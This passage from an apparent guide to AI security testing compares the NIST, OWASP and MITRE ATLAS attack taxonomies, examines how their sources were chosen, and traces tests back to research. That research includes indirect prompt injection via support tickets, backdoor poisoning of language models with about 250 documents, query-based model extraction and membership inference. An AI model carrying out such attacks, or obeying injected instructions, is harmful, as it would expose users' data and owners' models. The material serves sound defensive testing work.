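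Testers can prevent this by describing the attack before giving any ID numbers. An entry might read: "Customer's ticket with a hidden instruction to fetch a password. Goal: privacy. NISTAML.015 and NISTAML.039 (March 2025), AML.T0051.001, LLM01:2025, AITG-APP-02 (version 1)." Readers can see from the first sentence what the testers tried and work out which attacks they left out.

### Model theft

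With indirect prompt injection, the lists at least agree roughly on what the attack is. They agree less about stealing a model.

The Exchange's matrix has three rows for model theft. In *model exfiltration*, the attacker copies the model by querying it, as with the car-valuation service in the first section. In a direct runtime leak, the attacker breaks into the deployed system and takes the model. In a development-time leak, the attacker takes it from the engineers' environment. All three cause the same harm but need different defences, since limiting the number of queries doesn't stop an attacker from copying the model file.

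Vassilev and colleagues have one class, model extraction (NISTAML.031), which covers attacks that use queries. They leave attacks on the platform to conventional security taxonomies, so the other two rows mostly have no counterpart. Even the best match is loose, because they define the goal of extraction as information about the model's architecture and parameters, whereas the Exchange describes exfiltration as harvesting inputs and outputs. Suppose a tester's imitation of the valuation service gives nearly the same prices as the original. The theft has plainly succeeded in the Exchange's terms, but in NIST's terms the tester has something close to a functionally equivalent model and may have learned nothing about how the original is built.

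A tester who used the generative half of NIST's index as a checklist would also miss model extraction, because the index lists it only under predictive AI. Yet the chapter on generative AI describes the attack and reports that researchers extracted part of the internal structure of commercial language models through queries alone.

NIST files model extraction under privacy, which may surprise a customer who takes "privacy" to mean personal data. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers in this field also use the word for the confidentiality of the model. The Exchange has a separate heading for model confidentiality.

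OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications used to have an entry called Model Theft. The 2025 edition covers this under Unbounded Consumption, which is mainly about users running up costs or exhausting the system, and includes extraction through queries as an example. The AI Testing Guide has one test for model extraction and another for theft during development. Going by the titles, no test covers someone breaking into the deployed system and copying the model.

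A test report that lists "model theft: passed" should state whether the testers tried to copy the model's behaviour, work out its parameters or steal the file, because "model theft" can mean any of the three.

### What the lists leave out

NIST's report covers only attacks, so the AI Testing Guide's tests for things like hallucination and explainability don't fit any of the report's classes. OWASP's Exchange similarly limits its analysis of unwanted model behaviour to manipulation by attackers, leaving out general inaccuracy and bias. The 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is broader and includes misinformation, which a model can produce without being attacked. A supplier can therefore map a hallucination test to the Top 10, but the customer won't find a NIST equivalent.

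The lists also treat ordinary security differently. ATLAS includes conventional steps when an attack on an AI system uses them. The Exchange focuses on assets specific to AI, such as training data and prompts. Its matrix has only two catch-all rows for generic threats, and OWASP refers readers to other sources on protecting, say, a user database, so a company that tests everything in the AI-specific rows still needs a penetration test.

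OWASP says that its Top 10 for LLMs is intentionally incomplete and gives the security of prompts as an example of what it leaves out. It presumably means the text that users send, because the 2025 edition has an entry for leaked system prompts. Vassilev and colleagues describe their taxonomy as covering the most widely studied and currently effective attacks. They chose these from the research literature, so an attack that nobody has written up is unlikely to be included.

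The OWASP AI Exchange's own pages list slightly different threats. *Input threats* includes forging or altering structured messages between agents, which has no row in the Exchange's matrix. Someone testing a multi-agent system should use the list in *Input threats*.

### Editions

Identifiers from these lists need an edition for the same reason that AISVS numbers need a version. In the Top 10, LLM10 meant Model Theft before the 2025 edition and now means Unbounded Consumption, so a test report that mentions "LLM10" without a year could refer to either.

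NIST's report has two editions. The "2023" edition appeared in January 2024 and has no index of attacks. NIST announced the index as a new section of the 2025 edition, so a report that cites the 2023 edition alongside a NISTAML number probably mixes up the two editions.

The classes also changed. In the earlier edition, Vassilev and colleagues divided indirect prompt injection into four kinds of violation: availability, integrity, privacy and abuse. The 2025 edition no longer has abuse as a class. It has misuse, which now means getting around the owner's restrictions and has only NISTAML.018 listed under it in the index, so the two terms are not interchangeable. Direct prompt injection, once the title of a section, is now part of a broader class called direct prompting attacks.

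In the 2023 edition, NIST's supply chain section included deserialization vulnerabilities, in which opening a saved file can run an attacker's code. The 2025 section concentrates on poisoned data and models, and mentions conventional software flaws only as background. An old mapping that places a test of unsafe model files in NIST's supply chain class may therefore have no matching entry in the new edition.

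The 2025 index can be unreliable even in the right edition. Since 3 June 2025, NIST's catalogue page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on page x, which contains every number for predictive AI and the first few for generative AI. The index and the body also differ in places. NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017, for attacks on availability through indirect injection, appear only in the body. The index lists NISTAML.037 under privacy as "Training Data Attacks", but in the body it marks a passage about poisoning. The safest course is to read the passage a number belongs to and cite both the passage and the number.

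When it released the 2025 edition, NIST (2025) said it planned to update the report every year. The Exchange changes continuously and has no editions. In December 2025 its matrix had rows called "Model theft through use" and "Denial of model service". By October 2026 these had become "Model exfiltration" and "AI resource exhaustion", and OWASP had changed its description of the matrix from showing "all threats and risks" to showing "the key threats and risks". As with the AISVS wiki, a report that cites the matrix needs to give the date it was read, and a saved copy is even better.

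## Finding out how the sources were chosen

Readers can use a dated identifier to find the text a tester used, but not to learn why the attack is in that text. If a customer asks why a supplier tested for indirect prompt injection, the supplier may say only that it is on everybody's list. That is a good reason if several groups examined the evidence separately and reached the same view, but a much weaker one if a single group wrote the entry and the others copied it.

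To find out how the sources were chosen, a reader can look at what each organization has published about its choices, who wrote the documents, and the references themselves.

### How each body chooses

ISO and IEC have the most formal rules. Under their Directives, which govern the drafting of all their standards, a normative reference should normally be to another ISO or IEC document. A committee can cite other documents normatively only if it recognises them as widely accepted and authoritative, and readers can obtain them. These conditions don't apply to the bibliography, where a committee can list whatever it found useful.

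National standards bodies then vote on the text as a whole. A draft International Standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A Technical Report needs only a simple majority. A country can object to a particular reference in its comments, but approval doesn't show that anybody opened the cited works.

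NIST chose its sources more informally. Vassilev and colleagues say their report is based on a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research. They also thank the people who commented on the draft, whose suggested references they call essential to improving it. The introductory pages don't give any search terms, databases or rules for including a paper.

Vassilev (2025) explains in a set of slides, *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, that the NIST report's count of works on arXiv comes from a search. He gives the exact result, 11,354, but not the query. The report has 449 numbered references, many of them older papers or web pages. Even if all of them had come from that search, they would make up only 4 per cent of the results. Leaving most of the literature out is reasonable, since nobody could read it all for a report of this kind. But without a stated rule for choosing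 sources, readers can't tell whether the authors rejected a missing attack or never came across it. Vassilev also asks in the slides for information on new attacks, defences and terms, so the contents of the next edition will depend partly on who writes in.

OWASP's account of the AI Exchange is mostly about the people who write it. There are more than 70 authors, whom OWASP says it selects and screens, while anyone else may offer input. The contributors' page lists people by name, often with an employer and a note of what they added. One contributor to the material on development security, for example, works for HiddenLayer, a company that sells protection for AI systems. This is useful to know when a guide recommends buying such protection, though it is no reason to distrust the material. The authors edit the Exchange in a public GitHub repository, so a patient reader can also find out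 who added a reference and when, which is much harder with an ISO standard.

OWASP's volunteers chose the Top 10 for LLM Applications by voting. For the first edition, in 2023, they wrote up 43 threats and cut them to ten over several rounds. The votes reflect the judgement of people who work with these systems, but they don't measure how often each threat occurs, and the voters had probably read many of the same papers. OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications has a firmer basis, because it takes most of its entries from test results that companies supply.

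MITRE accepts submissions to ATLAS, and its Center for Threat-Informed Defense ran a project called Secure AI to expand the list. The Center thanks 16 organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Siemens and five banks, for contributions up to April 2026. The project also set up a new process for outsiders to propose techniques, defences and case studies. A list built this way probably covers the problems of large companies better than those of a small firm with one chatbot.

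#### The ATLAS maturity labels

ATLAS is unusual among these lists in labelling the evidence behind each technique. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

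MITRE added the labels to version 5.0.0 of the ATLAS data in September 2025. According to Cunningham (2026), who manages research at the MITRE centre, the Secure AI project then added a filter that lets users sort the techniques by maturity.

The labels help a tester defend a test plan. If a customer objects that an attack is far-fetched, the tester can point to its "Realized" label. But MITRE's definition of that label requires only one incident, so a technique used once gets the same label as one that attackers use every day. A "Feasible" attack may be easy but not yet have appeared in a reported incident. Labels also need a version number, because a technique can move up when new evidence arrives.

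#### What a systematic review adds

Researchers doing a systematic review decide in advance which databases to search, which search terms to use, and which rules determine whether a paper is kept or dropped. They then report how many papers remained after each step, so another team can repeat the process and see what the first search missed. Many follow PRISMA, a set of guidelines from medical research for reporting such reviews.

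Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) say they followed PRISMA in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*. They include a flow diagram of the records they identified, screened, excluded and kept. None of the bodies above has published anything like it for the lists that testers use.

PRISMA covers reporting, though, and a well-reported search can still be a poor one. Srivastava and colleagues set out to review automated red teaming, but the papers they collected mention image datasets far more often than red-teaming benchmarks. One of those datasets is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which they acknowledge has no direct connection with their subject. Their search evidently brought in a lot of general machine learning research, and readers can see this because the review describes what the search found.

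A few sentences on how a testing guide's sources were chosen would be a large improvement on current practice, even without a full systematic review. A guide could include a note like this: "On 1 March we searched arXiv and two conferences for 'indirect prompt injection'. We kept papers that tested attacks on a complete application and dropped those that tested attacks only on a model. Reviewers of our draft suggested four more." A reader could then judge whether the search suits an assistant that reads support tickets.

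### When several sources are really one

The AI Testing Guide's sources include the AI Exchange, the NIST report, and a guide to red teaming agents that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, produced with the AI Exchange. Vassilev says that NIST is collaborating on agent security with OWASP's GenAI Security Project, which publishes the Top 10 for LLM Applications. Someone who follows the three references will therefore repeatedly find the same organisations.

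The links with formal standards are even closer, and they are deliberate. The roadmap in OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter* includes feeding version 1.0 of the Exchange into at least the AI Act and ISO/IEC 27090, and later aligning it further with MITRE ATLAS, NIST, the Top 10 for LLM Applications and the work of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. OWASP says it has contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090 and 50 to the AI Act standards. It has since set up an *ISO Liaison Working Group* to connect its guidance formally with ISO's.

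Rob van der Veer, who founded the Exchange, also works on ISO/IEC 27090 and, according to OWASP AI Exchange's *Connect with us*, is a co-editor in the European group that writes the security standard for the AI Act. In slides for the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, he said that the European committee had adopted content from the Exchange "verbatim". In *OWASP's role in standardization*, a message to OWASP's board, van der Veer (2025) reported that the Exchange's framework had gone into both standards.

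These accounts come from people with an interest in the Exchange's success, and comments and votes may have changed the text considerably since. The only way to know how much of the Exchange's material remains in a particular clause is to compare the two.

Copying from the Exchange is hard to spot because OWASP publishes it under CC0, which lets anyone reuse the text without naming the source. A consultant's checklist, a company's internal policy and a national guideline could all contain the same uncited paragraph, so a missing citation isn't evidence that a document was written independently. Searching the web for a distinctive sentence takes a minute and can find exact copies. If somebody has reworded the text, an unusual structure can still reveal the source, such as the Exchange's division of model theft into three threats.

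#### What makes agreement informative

Two sources support a claim independently if each could have contradicted it. Suppose a guide cites the AI Exchange, ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft European standard for the claim that limiting the number of queries makes a model harder to copy. If all three use a paragraph that first appeared in the Exchange, the guide has one source that has been through two more rounds of review. Those reviews are useful because experts from many countries had a chance to object, but they don't add experimental evidence.

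Now suppose a university team tried to copy a model with and without a limit on queries and found that the limit made copying harder, and a company separately found the same effect in its own logs. Either could have found that the limit made no difference, so their agreement is stronger evidence, even if both took their terminology from OWASP.

Research papers need the same care. In the NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues, the pages on indirect prompt injection cite one paper, reference 146, for hidden instructions, malicious emails that spread themselves, a model that forwards emails to an attacker, a model that coaxes a user into revealing their name, and filtering as a defence. A guide could base five tests on those pages and cite NIST separately for each, even though all five come from the same paper.

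#### The case for shared authors

People who work on these documents regard the overlap as an achievement, and they have a point. Few people know the field well, and a standard written without them would be worse. Shared authors also help keep terms consistent, so readers are less likely to meet one term with several meanings, as with the three meanings of "model theft".

In April 2026 seven organisations formed a group called MOSAIC to coordinate their guidance. They include OWASP, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. The announcement, SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026), describes a practitioner who opens ten documents from ten respected bodies and finds ten definitions of "AI risk". The members plan to agree on definitions of safety, security and risk. The AI Exchange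 has already contributed a shared taxonomy that links terms and controls across the participants' standards.

This is convincing for vocabulary, because definitions exist to be agreed on and it hardly matters who proposed them. It is less convincing for factual claims, such as that an attack is common or that a defence works, because a mistake in one document can spread to all the others. OWASP says that the Exchange "represents the consensus on AI security and privacy", and cites its contributions to international standards as a reason. But if the Exchange supplied part of the text of those standards, they were always likely to agree with it. The better MOSAIC does its job, the less a reader should infer from finding the same statement in several members' documents.

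### Fifty references from the NIST report

A reference list can show more about how sources were chosen than the authors' description of their method, and sorting part of one takes only an hour or two. The table covers the first 50 numbered references in the 2025 report by Vassilev and colleagues. NIST publishes no such breakdown, so we made the counts ourselves from the information in each entry, including its year.

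| What the entry names | 2011–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023–2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A peer-reviewed journal, conference or workshop | 16 | 10 | 1 | 27 |
| A preprint only | 2 | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| A company's web page or document | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| A government page or university report | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 11 | 21 | 50 |

The 27 peer-reviewed entries include four workshop papers, which often get a lighter review, and one paper that appears twice.

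Slightly more than half the entries are peer-reviewed, which sounds reassuring until we look at the dates. Of the 21 entries from 2023 and 2024, only one names a peer-reviewed venue. It is a paper on the gap between academic attacks and real ones, and one of its authors, Hyrum Anderson, is also an author of the NIST report. (Authors of the report also helped to write two of the preprints.)

Judging by their titles, seven of the 11 recent preprints are about language models, but none of the 27 peer-reviewed entries are. If the rest of the list is similar, a guide that relies on the report is drawing mostly on peer-reviewed research for evasion or poisoning of older kinds of model, and much more on preprints and company pages for attacks on chatbots and agents.

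The first 50 entries may not represent the whole list, because it is in alphabetical order and they run only from Abadi to Buzaglo. Six have the same first author, Battista Biggio, who published early work on attacks against machine learning, which raises the number of older reviewed papers. All seven company pages come from Anthropic, Arthur and Meta AI, which NIST files under A. The sample also covers only 11 per cent of the list. A random sample would give a more reliable figure for the whole report.

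#### Preprints that were later published

"Preprint only" describes a paper's entry in the list, and the paper may since have gone through peer review, as at least seven of the 14 have. The three oldest, including the paper that introduced the language model GPT-3, had all appeared in a reviewed journal or conference by the end of 2020, more than four years before the NIST report came out. The labels can be arbitrary. Entries 20 and 21 both have Anish Athalye as first author and both appeared in 2018 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, but NIST lists one as a conference paper and the other as a preprint.

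Four of the recent preprints have also been published at conferences, two in 2024 and two at ICLR in April 2025, a month after NIST released its report. The ICLR papers are a benchmark of harmful behaviour by agents and a study of simple jailbreaks. With these corrections, at least 34 of the 50 entries are peer-reviewed, including at least five of the 21 recent ones.

Searching for a preprint's title can turn up a published version, so it is worth doing before dismissing or citing the paper. The published version is usually better to cite, since reviewers may have asked for changes to the results.

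The importance of peer review depends on what a paper claims. If a preprint reports that an attack works on a named model, and the code has been released, a tester can run the attack to check, which conference reviewers seldom do. A claim that a defence stops nearly all attacks needs more caution, because a tester can't confirm it by rerunning the paper's examples. A guide that waited for peer review would also fall behind. One preprint in the sample, on planting insecure suggestions in coding assistants, came out in January 2023 and was presented at a conference in May 2024.

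Company pages are good evidence that a product exists. The NIST report cites Meta's documentation for Prompt Guard and Arthur's product page for Shield in a sentence about defences that developers have designed against prompt injection. The two pages support that sentence, but they wouldn't support a guide that cited the NIST report to show that such products work.

### Errors in citations

The NIST report's reference list was carefully produced, but it contains mistakes. Reference 34 is a 2019 paper on training models with partly labelled data, but its DOI, the permanent identifier that should lead to the paper, belongs to reference 33, which is about how society might adapt to advanced AI. Reference 410 has the DOI of reference 408. Reference 449 is about poisoning the documents that a language model retrieves, but its link leads to the 2020 paper that introduced this kind of retrieval.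 References 94 and 95 are the same paper.

These errors do the report little harm because the cited works exist and readers can find them by title. But a program that checks references by identifier could get wrong results, and a guide writer who copies the entries without opening the works could repeat the errors.

Old editions are another common problem. In August 2026, the references page of OWASP's AI Exchange still listed NISTIR 8269, a 2019 draft taxonomy that NIST replaced with the AI 100-2 reports. The same page also lists "NIST threat taxonomy", so a reader could easily count one line of work as two sources.

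Sometimes the cited work can't support the claim. Srivastava and colleagues report that attackers who adapt to a defence got past many recent defences more than 90 per cent of the time, and cite their reference 38. Earlier in the paper, reference 38 is the Cloud Security Alliance's advice on threat modelling. The same document is unlikely to contain both. The result may well be correct, but a guide that copied the figure and its reference number would send readers to the wrong document. Following PRISMA doesn't prevent this kind of error.

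People can also describe a document's status differently from the document itself. In his slides, Vassilev calls the NIST report "a foundational standard", but in the report he and his co-authors describe it as voluntary guidance. When two sources differ on a document's status, the document itself is the one to cite.

Eight of the 50 entries in the sample are web pages or documents on company and government sites, which can change or disappear. Five of these entries give the date the authors viewed the source. The entry for Arthur's Shield gives only a year, so if the company rewrites that page, readers can't tell what the authors saw.

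#### Invented references

Language models can produce convincing references to works that don't exist, and some of these have reached official reports and reviewed papers. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government after an academic found invented references in it. Deloitte had used a language model for part of the work. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 invented citations in some 50 papers that reviewers had accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

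Neither case involved a security testing guide, but such guides regularly cite NeurIPS papers, and consultants write test reports. An invented reference can look much like a real one with the wrong DOI, because either link may open a different paper. Readers can normally tell them apart by searching for the exact title and then checking the conference's own list of papers.

### Naming the passage

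Most of these errors would be easier to catch if writers said which part of a source they relied on. HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies companies' information security, does this in its material on AI. For each threat, it lists the documents that discuss it, with their dates and usually the section to read. It lists commercial sources separately.

HITRUST's page on evasion lists 11 documents under "authoritative sources" and gives a location in ten of them. For the NIST document, it cites section 2.1 of the 2023 edition. In the 2025 edition, section 2.1 is a general classification of attacks, and evasion is in section 2.2. Because HITRUST names the edition, a reader with the 2025 version can tell that the section number refers to the older one.

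The practice lets a reader check all ten locations in an afternoon, which would be impossible with only a list of titles, because the documents run to hundreds of pages. It doesn't guarantee that the sources are good or independent. Three of the 11 documents come from ENISA, and one of the "authoritative sources" is Wikipedia.

A guide writer can also state what the passage is evidence for. For the support assistant, an entry might read: "A hidden instruction can make a model leak data from resources it can access. NIST AI 100-2e2025, section 3.4.3, page 53. This passage shows that researchers have demonstrated the attack, but it doesn't cover how often the attack happens."

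## Tracing a test back to the research it cites

Citing a specific passage helps a reader find the right page of the NIST report, but that page usually summarises other people's papers. Each paper describes an experiment on a particular system, often a small or old one, and the test in the guide depends on the result of that experiment.

A paper may measure how often an attack works, in addition to showing that it is possible and how to test for it. One success is enough to show that an attack is possible, but a success rate describes the system the researchers tested and can be badly wrong for another.

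### Evasion

Most evasion tests for image models trace back to *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They had full access to several image classifiers and searched for the smallest change to each image that would produce a wrong label. The changes they found were too small for people to notice. Many of the altered images also fooled networks trained with different settings or on different pictures, which is why the tester in the horse example can practise on a substitute model.

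In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced the slow search for adversarial images with a single calculation of which way to change each pixel. One of their networks misclassified 89.4 per cent of the handwritten digits they altered this way. When they included altered images in training, the figure fell to 17.9 per cent. Testers can reuse the method with little computation, but the percentages apply only to those digits, those networks and that size of change.

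Test results also depend on the attack used. Earlier researchers had reported that defensive distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) designed stronger attacks that succeeded every time, with or without the defence. The 0.5 per cent figure had mostly reflected the weakness of the earlier attacks. A guide that cites only a 2014 attack paper therefore sends testers to a method that researchers had greatly improved on within three years.

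Many newer models read text and images together, but Vassilev and colleagues report that this doesn't seem to make a model more robust if its developers train it only on clean data. The text may therefore not expose an altered picture. They also warn that papers on defences against evasion and poisoning are "routinely incomparable" because the researchers make different assumptions. A guide shouldn't rank defences by comparing percentages from different papers.

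### Poisoning

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a simple kind of model that draws a boundary between two classes. They trained it on 100 images to tell one handwritten digit from another. Adding a single crafted example to the training data raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on proportionally more text, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. An attacker therefore does not always need to poison a share as large as one example in a hundred, which for a large language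 model would be an enormous amount of text.

The backdoor made the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, which is easy to measure and fairly harmless. The study doesn't establish that 250 documents could train a model to do something more complicated, such as fetching a password, or that 250 would be enough for much larger models.

The result gives testers a reason to consider the number of poisoned documents as well as their share of the data. If a company fine-tunes its support assistant on old tickets, the tester should ask how many tickets one outsider could file. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data, so applying the result here is reasonable, although the threshold for a particular assistant could be well above or below 250 documents.

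Some kinds of poisoning need a different source from the 2025 study. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model and send their updates to a central server. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker usually has to control a large percentage of the participants to ruin such a model's accuracy. A guide that cited that study for a federated system would make this attack look much easier than it is.

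### Model extraction

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues copied models on commercial services, including Amazon's, by sending them queries. The simplest models calculate a confidence value from a formula with a fixed number of unknown parameters. Each answer gives the attacker an equation in those parameters, and with enough equations the attacker can solve for them. One model that recognised digits took 650 queries and a little over a minute to copy.

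Vassilev and colleagues cite later work showing that exact extraction is impossible, and that even a functionally equivalent copy can take too much computation to produce. These limits don't protect the car-valuation service, because its rival needs only an imitation that gives similar prices.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer of several commercial language models by querying them. This cost less than 20 dollars for two of OpenAI's smaller models. The method needed detailed information about the probabilities of different words, and OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers warned them. The price applies to the services as they were then, and the paper doesn't show that anyone could extract a whole language model, but it still shows that attackers can extract part of one in production.

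The same research supports common advice from the OWASP AI Exchange, which recommends limiting the rate of queries and obscuring confidence values because many attacks depend on detailed output. Vassilev and colleagues agree that limiting queries can help, but warn that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around the limits. They also describe extraction through side channels, such as the electromagnetic signals a device gives off while running a model, and a test that only sends queries won't cover these attacks.

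### Indirect prompt injection and reference 146

The NIST report cites reference 146 for five different claims, as the previous section showed. That reference is *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues. They tested Bing Chat, code-completion tools and some applications of their own built on GPT-4. They placed instructions in material that the system would read, such as a web page, and recorded what the system did. Their demonstrations show convincingly that the attack is possible and give testers a range of outcomes to try for, but they don't measure how often each outcome occurs.

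Section 3.4 of the NIST report cites this paper 12 times, and its part on availability, section 3.4.1, cites nothing else. A tester who files a ticket to stall the support assistant's queue, and cites NISTAML.016 or NISTAML.017 to justify the test, is therefore relying on one group's demonstrations from early 2023.

Other parts of section 3.4 have broader support. Vassilev and colleagues cite at least two further works for attacks that send private data to an outside address. They cite two papers for planting false documents in a collection that a model searches, and one of these describes an attack with a single document. They cite only reference 146 for the email that spreads itself. A guide writer can check this in half an hour by listing each claim with its reference numbers.

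Relying on one paper is less of a problem when the claim is that something can happen, because a tester can try it directly, for example by filing a ticket and seeing whether the queue stalls. A claim about how often it happens is much harder to check this way, because one tester's results would come from a different system. Benchmarks such as AgentDojo are meant to measure frequency for agents.

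Testers can follow OWASP's guidance on judging likelihood without a published rate. For indirect injection, they consider how easily an attacker could get altered data into the system unnoticed. Anyone can file a support ticket, so the likelihood is high for the assistant, regardless of what happened to Bing Chat in 2023.

### Membership inference

The AI Testing Guide's test for membership inference, AITG-MOD-04, has a longer research history, and the findings have changed a great deal. Vassilev and colleagues trace the attack to a 2008 study in which researchers worked out whether a person's DNA was in a mixed sample.

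Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They attacked models on Google's and Amazon's cloud services, which returned predictions but no details of how the models worked. One model, trained on 10,000 records, sorted shoppers into 100 types by what they had bought.

For this attack, the researchers trained 20 imitations of the target, called *shadow models*, on similar records. They knew which records each shadow model was trained on, so they could train another program to distinguish a model's answers on its training records from its answers on other records. They then used that program on the real target's answers.

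In their introduction, Shokri and colleagues give the attack's median accuracy as 94 per cent against Google's model and 74 per cent against Amazon's. In the body of the paper, they report the same figures as median *precision*, the share of records flagged as training data that really were. The attack flagged almost every member (a record in the training data), and the researchers tested it on equal numbers of members and non-members. A precision of 94 per cent therefore means about six false alarms for every 100 non-members, and 74 per cent means about 35.

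Both targets had also memorised much of their training data. Google's model classified 99.9 per cent of its training records correctly but only 65.6 per cent of new ones. On hospital records, where that gap was smaller, precision was above 70 per cent for only half of the medical procedures the model predicted. The paper is good evidence that the attack is possible without inside knowledge, and it gives testers a method, but its 94 per cent figure is little guide to how well the attack would work on a model that has memorised less.

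Training reduces a model's *loss*, a measure of how wrong its answers are, on the records it learns from. An attacker can therefore guess which records were used in training without shadow models, by flagging every record whose loss is below some threshold. According to *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), this comes "surprisingly close" to the accuracy of the attack with shadow models.

#### How a good average can hide a useless attack

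Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued that researchers were wrong to measure these attacks by their average accuracy. They compared two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies 0.1 per cent of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the second is right 50.05 per cent of the time for any given person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously threatens anyone's privacy.

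They therefore recommend fixing the *false-positive rate*, the share of non-members that the attack wrongly flags, at a low level such as 0.1 per cent. Testers then report the *true-positive rate* at that level, which is the share of members that the attack correctly flags.

Carlini and colleagues also designed an attack, LiRA, to do well on this measure. It accounts for some records being easier for a model than others. The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the record in question and half without it, and measures each one's confidence on that record. The attacker then checks which group the target model's confidence resembles more.

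The table gives their results for several attacks on models that sort small pictures into 100 classes. It includes an earlier attack by Long and colleagues, which makes confident guesses only about the most unusual records.

| Attack | Average accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models, as in Shokri and colleagues | 74.5% | 1.6% |
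| Long and colleagues | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The attack with the worst average finds more members than the two directly above it. The loss threshold does badly because a low loss often just means that a picture is easy to classify. On a different set of pictures, Carlini and colleagues found that only 48 per cent of the 1 per cent this attack rated most likely to be members actually were. None of the 1 per cent it rated least likely were members. The attack is therefore good at ruling people out, but that is of little use to someone trying to expose members.

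The hospital example from the first section shows the practical difference. Suppose the hospital trained a model on 1,000 patients with a particular illness, and an investigator has the records of all 101,000 people in the city, including those patients. We can use the figures for pictures for the arithmetic, although a real hospital model would have its own.

A loss threshold could reach 78 per cent average accuracy by flagging 96 per cent of the patients and 40 per cent of everyone else. The investigator would then have a list of 960 patients and 40,000 other people. Someone on the list would have a 2.3 per cent chance of being a patient, compared with 1 per cent for a resident picked at random.

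The investigator could tighten the threshold until it wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of the people without the illness, which is 100 people. At that setting the attack found 0.0 per cent of members, so the list would contain those 100 people and probably no patients. Flagging one resident in a thousand at random would find about one patient.

At the same setting, LiRA would produce a list of 276 patients and 100 others. Anyone on it would have a 73 per cent chance of being a patient, which is a serious breach of privacy. Yet LiRA's average accuracy is less than five percentage points higher than the loss threshold's. A hospital whose test report gives only the average can't tell which of these lists an attacker could produce.

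#### How the NIST report describes these papers

In the NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues, who invented the LiRA attack, and say that LiRA performs well on AUC (area under the curve). AUC averages an attack's performance over all false-positive rates, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. But Carlini and colleagues argue against using AUC to judge these attacks, because more than half of the score can come from false-positive rates above 50 per cent. A guide writer who read only the NIST report might choose LiRA and still use AUC to report its performance.

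The report is also misleading about how much computation the methods need. Vassilev and colleagues say that the technique from Shokri and colleagues involves thousands of shadow models and that LiRA needs fewer. Shokri and colleagues used between 10 and 100, depending on the data, while the main LiRA experiments used 64 or 256. A company that relied on the report might rule out the older method because it seems to require too much computation. Readers can easily find both mistakes by opening the papers.

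#### Language models

So far the targets have mostly been classifiers. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five attacks on Pythia, a family of language models with up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia was trained on a public collection of text, so they could take members from the part used for training and non-members from the part held back. No attack had an AUC above 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code. On Wikipedia articles, the best AUC against the largest model was 0.579.

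"Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?" gives two main reasons why it is usually hard to tell whether a document was in a model's training data. A large language model sees a huge amount of text, usually only about once, so it has less opportunity to memorise a particular document. The boundary between documents in the training data and those outside it is also blurred, because people repeat each other. In Wikipedia articles that the model had not seen, 32.5 per cent of seven-word sequences on average also appeared in its training data.

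Earlier papers had reported much higher AUC scores, of about 0.8. Duan and colleagues attribute these largely to the choice of test data. The non-members came from after the model's training cutoff, so an attack could succeed by recognising newer text. A company could make the same mistake with its support assistant by comparing tickets from 2023, which were in the training data, with tickets from 2026, which weren't. If the newer tickets mention a new product, the attack may only be detecting that product's name. The tester can avoid this by holding back some tickets at random before training and using those as non-members.

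Duan and colleagues also changed a few words in documents that had been in the training data. The attacks then classified these documents as non-members, often with more confidence than they did real non-members. Someone worried about a leaked address won't care that the model saw it with different punctuation, but this kind of test would classify the altered record as safe.

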